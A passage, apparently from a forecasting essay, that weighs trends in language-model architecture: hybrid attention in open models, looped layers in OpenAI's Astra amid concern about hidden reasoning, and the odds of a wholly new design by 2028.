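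Hybrids are gaining ground among open models. Alibaba, Moonshot AI, IBM, Nvidia and now Z.ai have all released them. In February, Z.ai's GLM-5 used DeepSeek's sparse attention throughout. By September, its GLM-5.3-Flash had Kimi-style linear attention in 34 of its 45 layers, as 李 reported in *Kimi 和 DeepSeek，为什么出现在同一张模型架构图里？* (2026). If Z.ai follows Moonshot's example, this smaller model is a trial for a larger one. The main threat to hybrids is a weakness that appears only at scale, like the one MiniMax found in multi-hop reasoning. A return to full attention by Moonshot or Alibaba would be strong evidence of such a problem, because both have already done the work of switching to hybrids.

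The case for looping rests heavily on one model, Astra, whose design OpenAI hasn't published. In open experiments, loops improve models less than separate layers do for the same computation, and they help little with factual recall. Looping could still spread quickly if it proves to be the cause of Astra's lower token use. The strongest reason it might not is concern about hidden reasoning. A voluntary or legal limit on opaque serial depth would rule out heavy looping but might still allow each layer to run twice.

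For a clean break within two years, a new design would have to rise unusually fast. It would have to exist already, at least inside a laboratory, and succeed in a very large training run by about the beginning of 2028. Pathway's published language results stop at a billion parameters, and Brumby began as a transformer. The estimate is as high as 10% mainly because AI systems now do a growing share of the research, so the slow pace of past changes may be a poor guide. The estimate would fall if another year of such research produced only better versions of attention and recurrence.
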